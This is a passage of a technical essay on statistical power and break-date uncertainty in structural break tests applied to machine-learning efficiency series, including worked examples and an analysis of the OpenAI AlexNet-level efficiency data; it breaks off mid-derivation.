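# Detecting accelerations in algorithmic efficiency: statistical power and event timing in structural break tests

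## What an efficiency series is and what a break in it would mean

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning is measured by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, with less computing power meaning higher efficiency. The requirement has fallen steeply since the early 2010s, as researchers found better network designs, training methods and data. An efficiency series is a set of dated estimates of this requirement, and a structural break test is a statistical method for judging whether the rate of progress in a series changed at some date. Economists have long used such tests on figures like output and inflation. Applied to an efficiency series, the tests might show whether progress sped up after researchers gained a new tool, such as a software library like TensorFlow or PyTorch, which let them build neural networks with far less code, or a new generation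 of GPUs, the chips used to train those networks. A more recent example is an AI system that writes the code itself.

### The same result for less computing power

Suppose that in 2015 a team uses 100 units of computing power to train an image classifier to 80% accuracy, and in 2016 a second team reaches 80% with 50 units. Researchers would say that efficiency has doubled. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this measure to deep learning. It measured computation in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training, so that faster chips and cheaper cloud services would not count as better algorithms. The approach comes from classical computer science, where the better sorting algorithm is the one that sorts the same list in fewer steps, whereas machine learning papers mostly reported record scores and ignored the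 computation used to reach them. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) had earlier collected records for chess programs, integer factoring and optimisation software, among others, and found that improvement tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

If the requirement halves every year, it runs 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25. On an ordinary axis, the first drop is eight times as large as the fourth, so progress seems to slow almost to a stop. If we instead plot the inverse, which is how Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the same history seems to show faster and faster growth. On a logarithmic axis, every halving moves the line by the same distance, so steady progress makes a straight line whether we plot the requirement or its inverse. As Grace pointed out, progress that slows by one measure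 always accelerates by some other, so the meaning of "acceleration" depends on the scale. On the logarithmic scale, it means that the requirement halves more often than it used to.

The slope of the line is therefore the number of efficiency doublings per year, or how many times the required computing power halves each year. Dividing twelve by the doubling time in months gives this rate, so the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown reported for image classification is 0.75 doublings per year. Where a source gives an overall gain instead, the rate is the base-2 logarithm of the gain divided by the number of years (Lu, 2026, *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*). A threefold gain in one year is about 1.58 doublings per year.

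| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Gain in one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 1 | 2-fold |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| 4 months | 3 | 8-fold |

Doubling times are a poor guide to the size of an acceleration. Shortening the doubling time from 16 months to 8 halves it, as does shortening it from 8 months to 4, but the first change adds 0.75 doublings per year and the second adds 1.5, so the second bend is twice as large.

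### Efficiency and capability scores

A capability score measures what a model can do, whatever it cost to train. Such scores rise with better algorithms, but they also rise when developers simply spend more computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the relation in one line:

C = k log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of training operations, k sets how many points a given multiplication of F adds, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Suppose that each tenfold increase in F adds 10 points, that developers increase F tenfold every two years, and that better algorithms add 5 points a year. The score then rises by 10 points a year. If developers begin increasing F tenfold every year, the rise speeds up to 15 points a year, even though algorithms are improving no faster than before.

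An efficiency comparison removes this ambiguity by holding performance fixed and comparing the computing power needed to reach it. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of benchmarks, so it is the more efficient model.

Efficiency is the better measure for studying research tools, but data on it are scarcer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that each point requires an estimate of training compute, a measure of capability and a release date. Developers often keep training compute secret. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models all score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. GLUE, a set of language tests, lasted nine months by Hernandez and Brown's count. As a result, an efficiency series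 often has only a handful of points.

Capability scores avoid part of this problem. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the overlap in the benchmarks the models were tested on. The research group Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index needs no estimate of training compute, and it does not end when one benchmark saturates. Searches for an acceleration since 2024 mostly use capability scores because the series are longer. However, a break in these series may come from more spending and chips as easily as from algorithmic improvements.

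Efficiency series also reflect things other than invention. Epoch AI thinks most of the measured gain may come from better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that growth in computing power drives much of the trend. Some inventions save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, so measured efficiency can improve as runs grow, even without new inventions. If so, a spending boom could also change the slope of an efficiency series.

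### A lasting change of pace and a one-off jump

In a hypothetical example, the compute needed to train a classifier starts at 4,096 units and halves every year, and a new tool arrives at the end of year 4.

| Year | No break | Slope break | Level shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 5 | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
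| 7 | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

A slope break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the third column, efficiency goes from doubling once a year to doubling twice a year and stays at that rate. A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old rate continues. In the last column, the tool brings an extra fourfold gain in efficiency in year 5, and efficiency then doubles once a year as before.

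The two columns hold the same number in year 6, so someone with measurements only from years 4 and 6 could not tell a slope break from a level shift. With noisy measurements, the two would remain hard to distinguish for longer. But ten years after the tool's arrival, the slope break would have saved an extra factor of 1,024, compared with still only four for the level shift.

Mixed cases are likely. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part holds everything back or the improving part nears a ceiling. For instance, if the low-level routines that run on a chip already reach 50% of its capacity, they can improve at most twofold. A spurt looks like a slope break while it lasts and like a level shift once it is over, so which one an analyst sees can depend on when the data end.

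### Why researchers look for breaks

Economists are interested in breaks mostly because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and they want to know how much this speeds up progress and whether the speed-up could sustain itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated this feedback many times with different plausible inputs and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the runs. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli uses "efficiency" for research output per unit of computing power, but takes its growth rate from estimates of algorithmic efficiency on fixed tasks. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to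 sustain itself. Their rough estimate of this gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%, with signs of a recent increase.

Estimates like these rely on surveys and assumptions, and a visible change in the slope of the efficiency series would be more direct evidence. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect "large and sustained increases in compute efficiency" if automation speeds up research. TensorFlow and PyTorch also saved researchers time, and both have public release dates. If the slope rose measurably after one of these releases, the size of the increase would give a first idea of how strongly the pace of progress responds to better tools. The analogy is loose, since a library saves its users some programming while an AI system may also choose the experiments, but the outcome is already on record.

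The tools could have had an effect even if the line shows no break. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the point about AI in research that a field may need more automation just to keep up its present pace. Computer chips are the standard example of a field that needs more and more effort to sustain the same rate of progress. Hernandez and Brown quote an estimate that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas in machine learning also become harder to find, a tool that made everyone much more productive might only have prevented a slowdown, and no break test can detect that effect.

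### Why a real break can go unnoticed

Noise is scatter around the trend that is unrelated to the pace of progress. It arises, for example, when one team tunes its training run more carefully than another, when a paper comes out half a year after the work, or when an estimate of computing power is wrong by a factor of two. These errors are large compared with the progress being measured. If one point is a factor of two above the trend line and another is a factor of two below it, their errors differ by two doublings, which is more than two and a half years of progress at 0.75 doublings per year.

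The errors are also likely to be serially correlated, meaning that neighbouring points tend to miss the trend line in the same direction, because models released close together share designs, code and often a developer. One lucky design shared by four successive models can put four points in a row below the line, which looks like a bend. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated series of 6 to 100 points with an interruption in the middle. Every method they tried underestimated the correlation, and the confidence intervals were generally too narrow, so an analyst who relies on such intervals will report too many breaks.

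A test's false positive rate and its power describe how often it goes wrong. If a test reports a break in 50 of 1,000 series whose pace never changed, its false positive rate is 5%, the usual target. Econometricians call this rate the size of the test. If the test reports a break in 300 of 1,000 series whose pace rose by half a doubling per year, its power against a change of that size is 30%. Power is higher for larger changes and for series with more points, and lower for noisier series. The same calculation can be reversed to find the smallest detectable change, which is the change in slope that the test would find with a stated power, by convention 80%.

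Failing to find a break is useful evidence against an acceleration only if the test had a good chance of detecting one. With 30% power, the test would miss 700 of the 1,000 imaginary series that accelerate. It would also report no break in 950 series with a constant pace, so 700 of the 1,650 series without a reported break would contain an acceleration. Somebody who began with even odds should therefore still put the chance of an acceleration at 42% after a negative result. With 80% power, that chance would drop to 17%.

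Epidemiologists use the same kind of design to evaluate new laws, usually with far better data. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use Italy's smoking ban of January 2005 as their example. With 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, each roughly 600 to 1,100, they could detect a fall of 11%. For studies with few time points, they recommend running simulations in advance to check whether the effect would be detectable at all. Efficiency series have few points and a lot of noise, so each one raises the question of how large an acceleration must be before anyone could detect it.

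The smoking ban also had a starting day, and hearts respond quickly to cleaner air. A software library has a release date, but it affects published results only after researchers have learned it, run experiments with it and written them up. An analyst who puts the break at the release, when the pace changed two years later, counts two years of the old pace as part of the new one, which makes the difference look smaller. Choosing the date that fits best is also risky, since a noisy series nearly always has a bend somewhere. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise researchers to fix the expected pattern, including any delay, before they look at the outcome. A delay also means that an acceleration must be larger to be detected, because it leaves less data for measuring the new slope. If a tool appears halfway through a seven-year series and takes two years to have an effect, only eighteen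 months of usable data remain.

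## How the Chow, sup-F and Bai-Perron tests work on short series

A break test compares the fit of one straight line through all the points with the fit of separate lines before and after some date. Two lines never fit worse than one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance scatter would explain. In a Chow test, the analyst chooses the break date in advance. The sup-F test searches for the date, and the Bai-Perron procedure also searches for the number of breaks. Each extra search makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a break, so the evidence has to be stronger.

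### A break date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published his test in 1960. It measures misfit by the residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the fitted line. In the version that Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives for a known break date, the statistic is

F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / k] / [RSS of two lines / (n − 2k)]

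Here n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters in each line, two for a trend line (a level and a slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the noise. If the pace never changed, F is usually near 1.

The following 12 invented points show efficiency every six months, in doublings above a baseline model. The underlying pace is 0.75 doublings per year up to year 2.5 and 1.5 afterwards, and each point is less than half a doubling from that trend.

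| Year | Doublings | Year | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

One line through all 12 points rises by 1.16 doublings per year and has an RSS of 2.659. Separate lines through the first six and the last six rise by 0.63 and 1.42 doublings per year, with a combined RSS of 1.092. So

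F = [(2.659 − 1.092) / 2] / [1.092 / 8] = 5.74

With two extra parameters and eight residual degrees of freedom, F exceeds 4.46 in 5% of series without a break. The p-value here, the chance of an F at least this large without a break, is 2.8%, so an analyst who had chosen year 2.5 in advance would report a break. These figures are exact only if the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance throughout the series.

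The two lines need not meet. In this example they are about half a doubling apart at the break, so F reflects both a change in slope and a jump in level. An analyst who is sure there was no jump can force the lines to join, which leaves only one extra parameter. F is then 9.4 against a threshold of 5.12. This is stronger evidence from the same 12 points, but it depends on the assumption of no jump, which is hard to check with so few points.

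A Chow test can give a significant result at a date when nothing changed if the series has a break at another date. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the effect of one variable on another tripled halfway through. The Chow statistic was 374 at the true date, but the statistics of 11 and 18 a quarter and three quarters of the way through were also significant at the 1% level. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, advise caution with fixed-date tests for this reason. A Chow test at the release date of a software library could be significant because of an unrelated change a year earlier.

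### Searching for the date

If nobody knows the date, the obvious approach is to try them all. With at least three points on each side, the 12 invented points allow seven dates:

| Last year before the break | RSS of two lines | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.041 | 6.22 |
| 1.5 | 1.199 | 4.87 |
| 2 | 1.158 | 5.19 |
| 2.5 | 1.092 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 1.473 | 3.22 |
| 3.5 | 1.283 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 1.995 | 1.33 |

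The largest value is at year 1, a year and a half before the pace actually changed. Comparing it with 4.46 would be wrong, because noise alone has a 5% chance of passing that threshold at each of the seven dates. The overall false positive rate will be well above 5%, but below the maximum of 35%, because neighbouring dates share most of their points and tend to raise false alarms together. The same problem arises less visibly when someone sees a bend in a chart and runs a single Chow test there, because they have already searched the dates by eye.

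In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed using the largest test statistic over all dates. Finding the correct threshold remained a problem for three decades because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break, and the usual theory does not cover such parameters. Andrews (1993) solved this problem for a wide class of models in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*. The test is now called the sup-F test, after "supremum", the mathematical term for the largest value.

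The search must leave out both ends of the series. Close to an end, one of the two lines rests on so few points that its slope is almost arbitrary, and a line through two points has no residuals at all. Andrews recommended leaving out 15% at each end when nothing is known about the date. The more dates the analyst tries, the higher the threshold. For large samples, the 5% thresholds for k times the largest F are:

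| Dates tried | One parameter | Two parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Middle 50% of the sample | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% (15% trimming) | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Many textbooks and lecture notes, including Zivot's, give 8.85 instead of 8.68. The 8.85 comes from the 1993 article, which used 10,000 simulated samples. After a reader found an error in the values for eight parameters, Andrews (2003) published a correction that repeated the simulation with 100,000 samples. The difference is unimportant in practice. Searching for the date more than doubles the threshold for a single parameter with either table.

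Trimming makes the sup tests less useful for studying recent progress. According to Hansen's 2012 lecture *Structural Breaks*, these tests have low power against breaks near the end of a sample. Andrews designed a separate test for the last few points, which compares how poorly the model fits them with how poorly it fits each earlier run of the same length. This works for long series, but a series of 12 points has only seven earlier runs of three. The last three points will therefore fit worst about one time in eight by chance, so the test cannot achieve a false positive rate as low as 5%.

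### Thresholds for long series and stable regressors

In the invented series, k times the largest F is 12.4. This exceeds the table's threshold of 10.78 for 25% trimming (three points out of 12), which indicates a break, but the result is unreliable. The p-value at year 1 would be 2.3% if the analyst had fixed that date in advance. Multiplying by the seven dates tried gives an upper limit of 16%, so the correct p-value is between 2.3% and 16%.

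One reason for the discrepancy is the length of the series. Analysts can calculate the sup statistic in three ways that agree in large samples. The F version divides by the noise around the two lines, with an allowance for the number of parameters. The Wald version leaves out this allowance. The LM (Lagrange multiplier) version divides by the noise around the single line, which is larger if there is a break. For the invented points, the results are 12.4, 18.7 and 7.3. With 15% trimming the threshold is 11.72, so the F and Wald versions indicate a break and the LM version does not. The LM version can never exceed the number of points, here 12, so it could pass the threshold only if the two lines fitted almost perfectly.

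The time trend causes another mismatch. As Hansen points out, Andrews's theory requires stationary regressors, meaning explanatory variables whose average and spread stay the same throughout the sample. Half the sample then holds about half the information on each parameter. In an efficiency series, the explanatory variable is the date, which always increases. Information about the slope depends on how widely the dates are spread around their average, so it grows roughly with the cube of the series' length. The first six of the 12 half-yearly points hold just 12% of the full series' information about the slope. The test statistics at different dates are therefore correlated differently from how Andrews assumed, and their maximum has a different distribution. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extends the theory to trends, but its results are also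 for large samples.

### Several breaks and the Bai-Perron procedure

Progress might change pace more than once, for instance after the release of a software library and again after a new generation of chips. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for this case in 1998 and published an efficient way to compute it in 2003. Casini and Perron (2018) review both in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*.

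The first choice is the minimum segment length, commonly 15% of the sample, which allows up to five breaks. In a 12-point series, 15% is fewer than two points, so a segment could contain only two points, which a line always fits perfectly. The minimum should therefore be at least three points.

The computer then fits a line to every admissible segment and stores its RSS. Dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones, can find the best set of break dates without trying every combination. The best placement of two breaks must combine a final segment with the best placement of one break in the points before it. So the computer finds the best single break for each possible end point, reuses those results to place two breaks, and continues in this way. A series of 200 points has about 2.5 billion ways to place five breaks but only 20,100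 segments. The 12 invented points have only ten ways to place two breaks with at least three points in each segment, so they don't need this method. The best of the ten puts the breaks after years 1 and 3.5 and lowers the RSS from 1.041 to 0.874.

To decide how many breaks to accept, the analyst can test sequentially, comparing no breaks with one, then one with two, and stopping at the first test that is not significant. In the example, the second break has an F of only 0.57. Each additional test adds a chance of a false positive, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each when testing for up to five breaks. Casini and Perron warn that the sequence can stop too early when no single break improves the fit much, as can happen if progress speeds up and later returns to its old pace. They recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit.

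Another way to choose is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises parameters:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln(n)

The lowest value wins. The number of parameters, p, includes the break dates, since the analyst estimates these from the data as well.

| Model | RSS | Parameters | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line | 2.659 | 2 | −13.1 |
| One break | 1.041 | 5 | −16.9 |
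| Two breaks | 0.874 | 8 | −11.6 |

BIC selects one break here, but its threshold is low. With 12 points, it selects one break over none whenever the largest F is above 3.44, while a Chow test requires 4.46 even for a single date fixed in advance. Noise alone exceeds 3.44 about 8% of the time at a single date, and more often when the largest F is taken over seven dates. Casini and Perron report that in Bai and Perron's 2006 simulations, the sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria such as BIC did.

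A 12-point efficiency series can support one break at most. A model with two breaks has eight parameters (three levels, three slopes and two dates), which leaves four degrees of freedom to estimate the noise. A model with five breaks would have 17 parameters, more than there are points.

Estima, which publishes an econometrics package, warns that the Bai-Perron method cannot handle a trend whose slope changes while the line stays connected, which is the type of break that matters most here. The fitted segments can jump at the break, and on noisy data they will. In the invented series, the best fit with a single break shows efficiency falling by 0.9 doublings at the break, a loss few researchers would believe, and then rising faster than before.

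### Evidence from simulations

Econometricians measure the false positive rate and power of these tests by simulation, but even their small samples are long compared with efficiency data. In *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008) build on Bai and Perron's finding that false positive rates and power depart substantially from the theory in smaller samples. They propose replacing the printed thresholds with thresholds simulated for each sample. This method performed substantially better for most kinds of data in samples down to 50 observations, which is still more than four times the length of a 12-point series.

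*Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time* (El-Shagi and Giesen, 2010) found that, with 100 observations, the sup-LM test reported false breaks only about two thirds as often as its significance level implies. Hansen, by contrast, warns that the sup-Wald test reports far too many in small samples. The results differ because the tests divide by different estimates of the noise. The Wald statistic uses the residuals around two lines, one fitted before the break and one after. Searching for the best-fitting date makes these residuals too small, which inflates the statistic. The LM statistic uses the residuals around a single line fitted to the whole series, and is conservative.

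El-Shagi and Giesen also measured power. They placed breaks in the middle of the sample and made them borderline significant for a test with a known date, which would detect about half of them. Even the best tests that had to search for the date detected fewer than 40%. Searching therefore reduced power moderately, and most of the misses were due to weak evidence for the breaks.

A bootstrap replaces the printed threshold with one made from the data. Boldea and Hall recommend always using one, even where printed values exist. The analyst

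1. fits a single line to the whole series, as if there had been no break;
2. multiplies each residual by a random number, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability;
3. adds the altered residuals back to the line, which gives an artificial series with similar noise and no break;
4. runs the full search on this series and records the largest F;
5. repeats this some 400 to 1,000 times and uses the value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed as the threshold.

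Each artificial series has the same dates as the original, so the threshold reflects the time trend and the small number of points. It also allows for noise whose spread changes over time. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall, 2018) showed that tests of this type are valid in large samples under general conditions, and its simulations gave reliable results at sample sizes common in macroeconomics.

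Using a bootstrap p-value instead of an asymptotic one can reverse a test's conclusion. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US economic growth for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The sup-Wald statistic was 27, just above the asymptotic 1% critical value of 26.72, and the asymptotic p-value was 0.008. The bootstrap p-value was 0.106, which is not significant even at the 10% level. About 200 observations were too few for the asymptotic critical values to be reliable, at least with seven parameters to test.

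If an efficiency series has independent, normally distributed errors, simulated thresholds would be essentially exact even with very few points, because the distribution of the largest F when there is no break does not depend on the true level, slope or amount of noise. With the seven dates of the invented example, the correct threshold for the largest F must lie between 4.46, the value for one date, and 9.76, the value that would be safe even if false alarms at different dates never coincided. The observed 6.22 is also in this range, so only a simulation could settle whether it counts as a break. An analyst who relied on the printed table would not know that the result was in doubt. Simulation corrects the false positive rate, but power remains low because simulation adds no information to the series.

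### Serially correlated errors

The bootstrap described above multiplies each residual by its own random sign, which destroys any serial correlation. This limitation matters for efficiency series. Hansen states that his version requires serially uncorrelated errors, and he describes tests for correlated errors as not well investigated.

Correlated errors can greatly increase the false positive rate. In the same layout of 12 points with no break, if each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the difference between the slopes before and after year 2.5 has 1.7 times the variance the formula assumes. Each fitted line also partly follows its run of correlated errors, so the variance estimated from the residuals is only 57% of the true noise variance. Together, these two effects inflate F roughly threefold. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would then report a break in about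 one series in five, even with the break date fixed in advance.

Econometricians correct for this by estimating the correlation from the residuals and increasing the noise estimate to match. Casini and Perron caution that tests with such corrections can still have distorted false positive rates, especially when the correlation is strong. A dozen residuals also provide little information about their correlation, and every method in Turner and colleagues' simulations underestimated it.

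The correction can also hide a real break. Timothy Vogelsang's 1999 simulations, which Casini and Perron discuss, examined shifts in the average of a series with serially correlated errors. For a fixed sample size, the power of the sup-LM test could fall towards zero as the shift grew. This happens because the test estimates the noise from a model without a break. If the shift is large, that model leaves a long run of positive residuals and a long run of negative ones, which looks like strong serial correlation. The correction then raises the noise estimate so much that the test no longer detects the shift. The test could miss a very sharp acceleration for the same reason.

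Versions based on the Wald statistic avoid this problem when there is only one break, because they estimate the noise after allowing for it, but all the common single-break tests lose power when there are two. Casini and Perron therefore prefer the sup-Wald test, or a variant that averages over dates and gives more weight to the largest values, and advise against any test based on the LM statistic. But Boldea and Hall recommend estimating the noise from the model without a break, because estimating it from the model with a break produces too many false positives in small samples. These recommendations conflict, and a short, correlated series is prone to both missed breaks and false positives. It is safer to simulate the chosen test on artificial series with plausible correlation and measure how often each error occurs.

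### How precisely the data can date a break

The search also gives an estimated break date, the one with the lowest RSS. The standard confidence interval around it comes from work by Bai, whose theory applies to breaks so large that any reasonable test would detect them. In *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, Elliott and Müller (2004) examined smaller breaks. They simulated series of 100 observations whose average shifts in the middle, and compared Bai's intervals with their own method, which tests each date in turn and keeps those that leave no sign of a second break elsewhere. Both methods are meant to contain the true date 95% of the time. The size of the shift is given in standard deviations of the noise, and the length of each interval or set is the number of dates it contains, out of 100.

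| Shift | Breaks detected | Bai interval contains true date | Length, Bai | Length, Elliott and Müller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 43% | 70% | 54 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 89% | 32 | 42 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 94% | 16 | 22 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 96% | 10 | 15 |

Elliott and Müller's sets contained the true date about 95% of the time in every row, but for the smallest shift they had to include more than three quarters of all dates. The standard intervals were shorter but missed the true date in three cases out of ten. They were still somewhat unreliable for breaks that a test almost always detects.

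In Hansen's growth data, Bai's method gives a 90% interval for the break date from mid-1979 to mid-1982, while Elliott and Müller's gives one from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011. Hansen considers it unclear whether the longer intervals are too long, and recommends calculating both. Bai's interval could support crediting a particular policy of the early 1980s, but Elliott and Müller's is also compatible with almost any event of the following thirty years.

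A shorter series needs a much larger break for the same precision. In this kind of problem, the difficulty of dating a break depends on the size of the shift multiplied by the square root of the number of observations. A shift of 1.2 standard deviations in a 12-point series is therefore about as hard to date as one of 0.4 in a series of 100, and the set of plausible dates would again cover roughly three quarters of the series. The break in the invented example is similarly hard to date, because the RSS is only 5% higher at year 2.5, where the pace changed, than at year 1, where the search placed the break. If one tool had come out at each of these dates, the data would not be enough to determine which one to credit.

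## OpenAI's AlexNet-level series, 2012 to 2019

The best-known efficiency series in deep learning has 16 points, six of which were records. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, published it in 2020. It covers the years in which TensorFlow, PyTorch and several generations of GPUs came out, so it seems a natural candidate for a break test. The series is no longer updated. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary for a wider audience, asked other researchers to submit missed records to a public list, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*. The newest image-recognition record on the list dates from May 2019, and as of January 2025 OpenAI had not changed the list since June 2020.

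### Counting the computing power

AlexNet is the neural network that started the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. It classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Hernandez and Brown used a fixed target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. A modern copy of AlexNet achieves this accuracy, while the original paper reported 83.0%.

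They then trained each later design until it matched the target. To calculate the total computation, they multiplied the operations per picture by the 1.28 million pictures in one pass through the data (an epoch) and by the number of epochs. The published totals are three times this product, which matches the usual allowance for the extra work of adjusting the network. AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations per picture and 90 epochs, for a total of 266 quadrillion operations. EfficientNet-b0, the last design in the series, takes about half as many operations per picture and four epochs, for a total of 6 quadrillion, a 44-fold reduction.

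For most designs, Hernandez and Brown used PyTorch's example code with its suggested settings, so the 2012 and 2014 networks ran on software written after they were designed. The count also excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic, higher GPU utilization and faster low-level code. A new chip or library can therefore affect this series only indirectly, by helping researchers find better designs.

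### Sixteen models and six records

The table lists all 16 models. The dates of the six records come from OpenAI's list, and the other dates are the months when the papers first appeared online. The 2020 paper's appendix labels the totals as teraflop/s-days, but they match its other figures only if the unit is quadrillions of operations.

| Model | Date | Quadrillion operations | Gain over AlexNet | Record |
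| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 266.1 | 1 | yes |
| VGG-11 | September 2014 | 367.7 | 0.7 | |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 61.4 | 4.3 | yes |
| ResNet-18 | December 2015 | 97.9 | 2.7 | |
| ResNet-34 | December 2015 | 118.5 | 2.2 | |
| ResNet-50 | December 2015 | 118.6 | 2.2 | |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | February 2016 | 73.1 | 3.6 | |
| Wide ResNet-50 | May 2016 | 308.0 | 0.9 | |
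| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 82.9 | 3.2 | |
| ResNeXt-50 | November 2016 | 115.3 | 2.3 | |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 24.0 | 11 | yes |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 12.9 | 21 | yes |
| MobileNet v2 | January 2018 | 20.2 | 13 | |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5x) | June 2018 | 15.4 | 17 | |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1x) | June 2018 | 10.8 | 25 | yes |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0 | 44 | yes |

The 16 models come from 13 papers, since the three ResNets share one paper and the two sizes of ShuffleNet v2 share another. No model set a record, or frontier point, in the 31 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet. *PyTorch* (2019) dates that library's first release to January 2017, which falls within this gap, so the records cannot show the pace of progress just before the release.

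A straight line fitted to the six records rises by 0.76 doublings per year, or one doubling every 15.8 months, which agrees with the published figure of 16. The paper's other comparisons, such as a 61-fold reduction in training compute for machine translation over three years, each have only two points, which is enough to estimate a rate but not to test whether it changed.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that using a target as low as AlexNet's accuracy tends to understate progress, because later networks were designed for much higher accuracies and reached AlexNet's early in training.

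### How noisy the series is

The power of a break test depends on s, the standard deviation of the points around the trend line. For the six records, s is 0.31 doublings. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from fitting two parameters to only six points. Even if the errors were independent and normal, the 95% interval would run from 0.18 to 0.89. For all 16 models, s is higher, at 1.1 doublings, mainly because many of them were not designed to save computation. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, for example, need more computation than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

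Hernandez and Brown also report how much individual training and design choices changed the results. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its inventors had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, a difference of 0.55 doublings. Changing how quickly the learning rate decays often improved a design's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on its final accuracy. Shrinking a ResNet to a size better suited to the target accuracy gained another factor of 2.1.

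The calculations below assume s = 0.5. This value lies between the two estimates and is about the size of the AlexNet discrepancy, but the published points are too few to confirm it. The results are proportional to s, so anyone who prefers s = 0.25 can halve them.

### The standard error of a change in slope

Suppose that n points spread evenly over L years, and that the slope may change at a fraction p of the way through. With t for the time in years, the model is

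efficiency in doublings = a + b·t + c·h + error

where h is zero before the break and t − pL after it. The coefficient c is the change in slope. Atmospheric scientists have used a trend model of this kind, with a change at a specified date, to work out how many years of data would reveal a slowdown in ozone loss (*On detection of turnaround and recovery in trend for ozone* gives the details).

A regression can estimate c only from the part of h that a straight line cannot imitate. Writing q for 1 − p, the variance of h is L²(q³/3 − q⁴/4), its covariance with t is L²(q²/4 − q³/6), and the variance of t is L²/12. The part of h that a straight line can imitate has a variance equal to the squared covariance divided by the variance of t. Subtracting it leaves L²p³q³/3. The variance of the estimated c is s² divided by n times this remainder, so its standard error is

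SE = s·√3 / (L·√n·(p(1 − p))^1.5)

The derivation assumes that the analyst knows the break date and that the errors are independent with constant variance. It also replaces sums over the points with integrals, which is a rough approximation for a dozen points. Finally, it assumes that the two lines meet at the break. Allowing for a jump there doesn't change the standard error if the break is in the middle of the series, because the estimates of the jump and the slope change are then uncorrelated. If the break is one year before the end of a seven-year series, allowing for a jump raises the standard error by 59%.

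For a series about as long as the AlexNet one, with 12 points over seven years, s = 0.5 and a break in the middle, the formula gives

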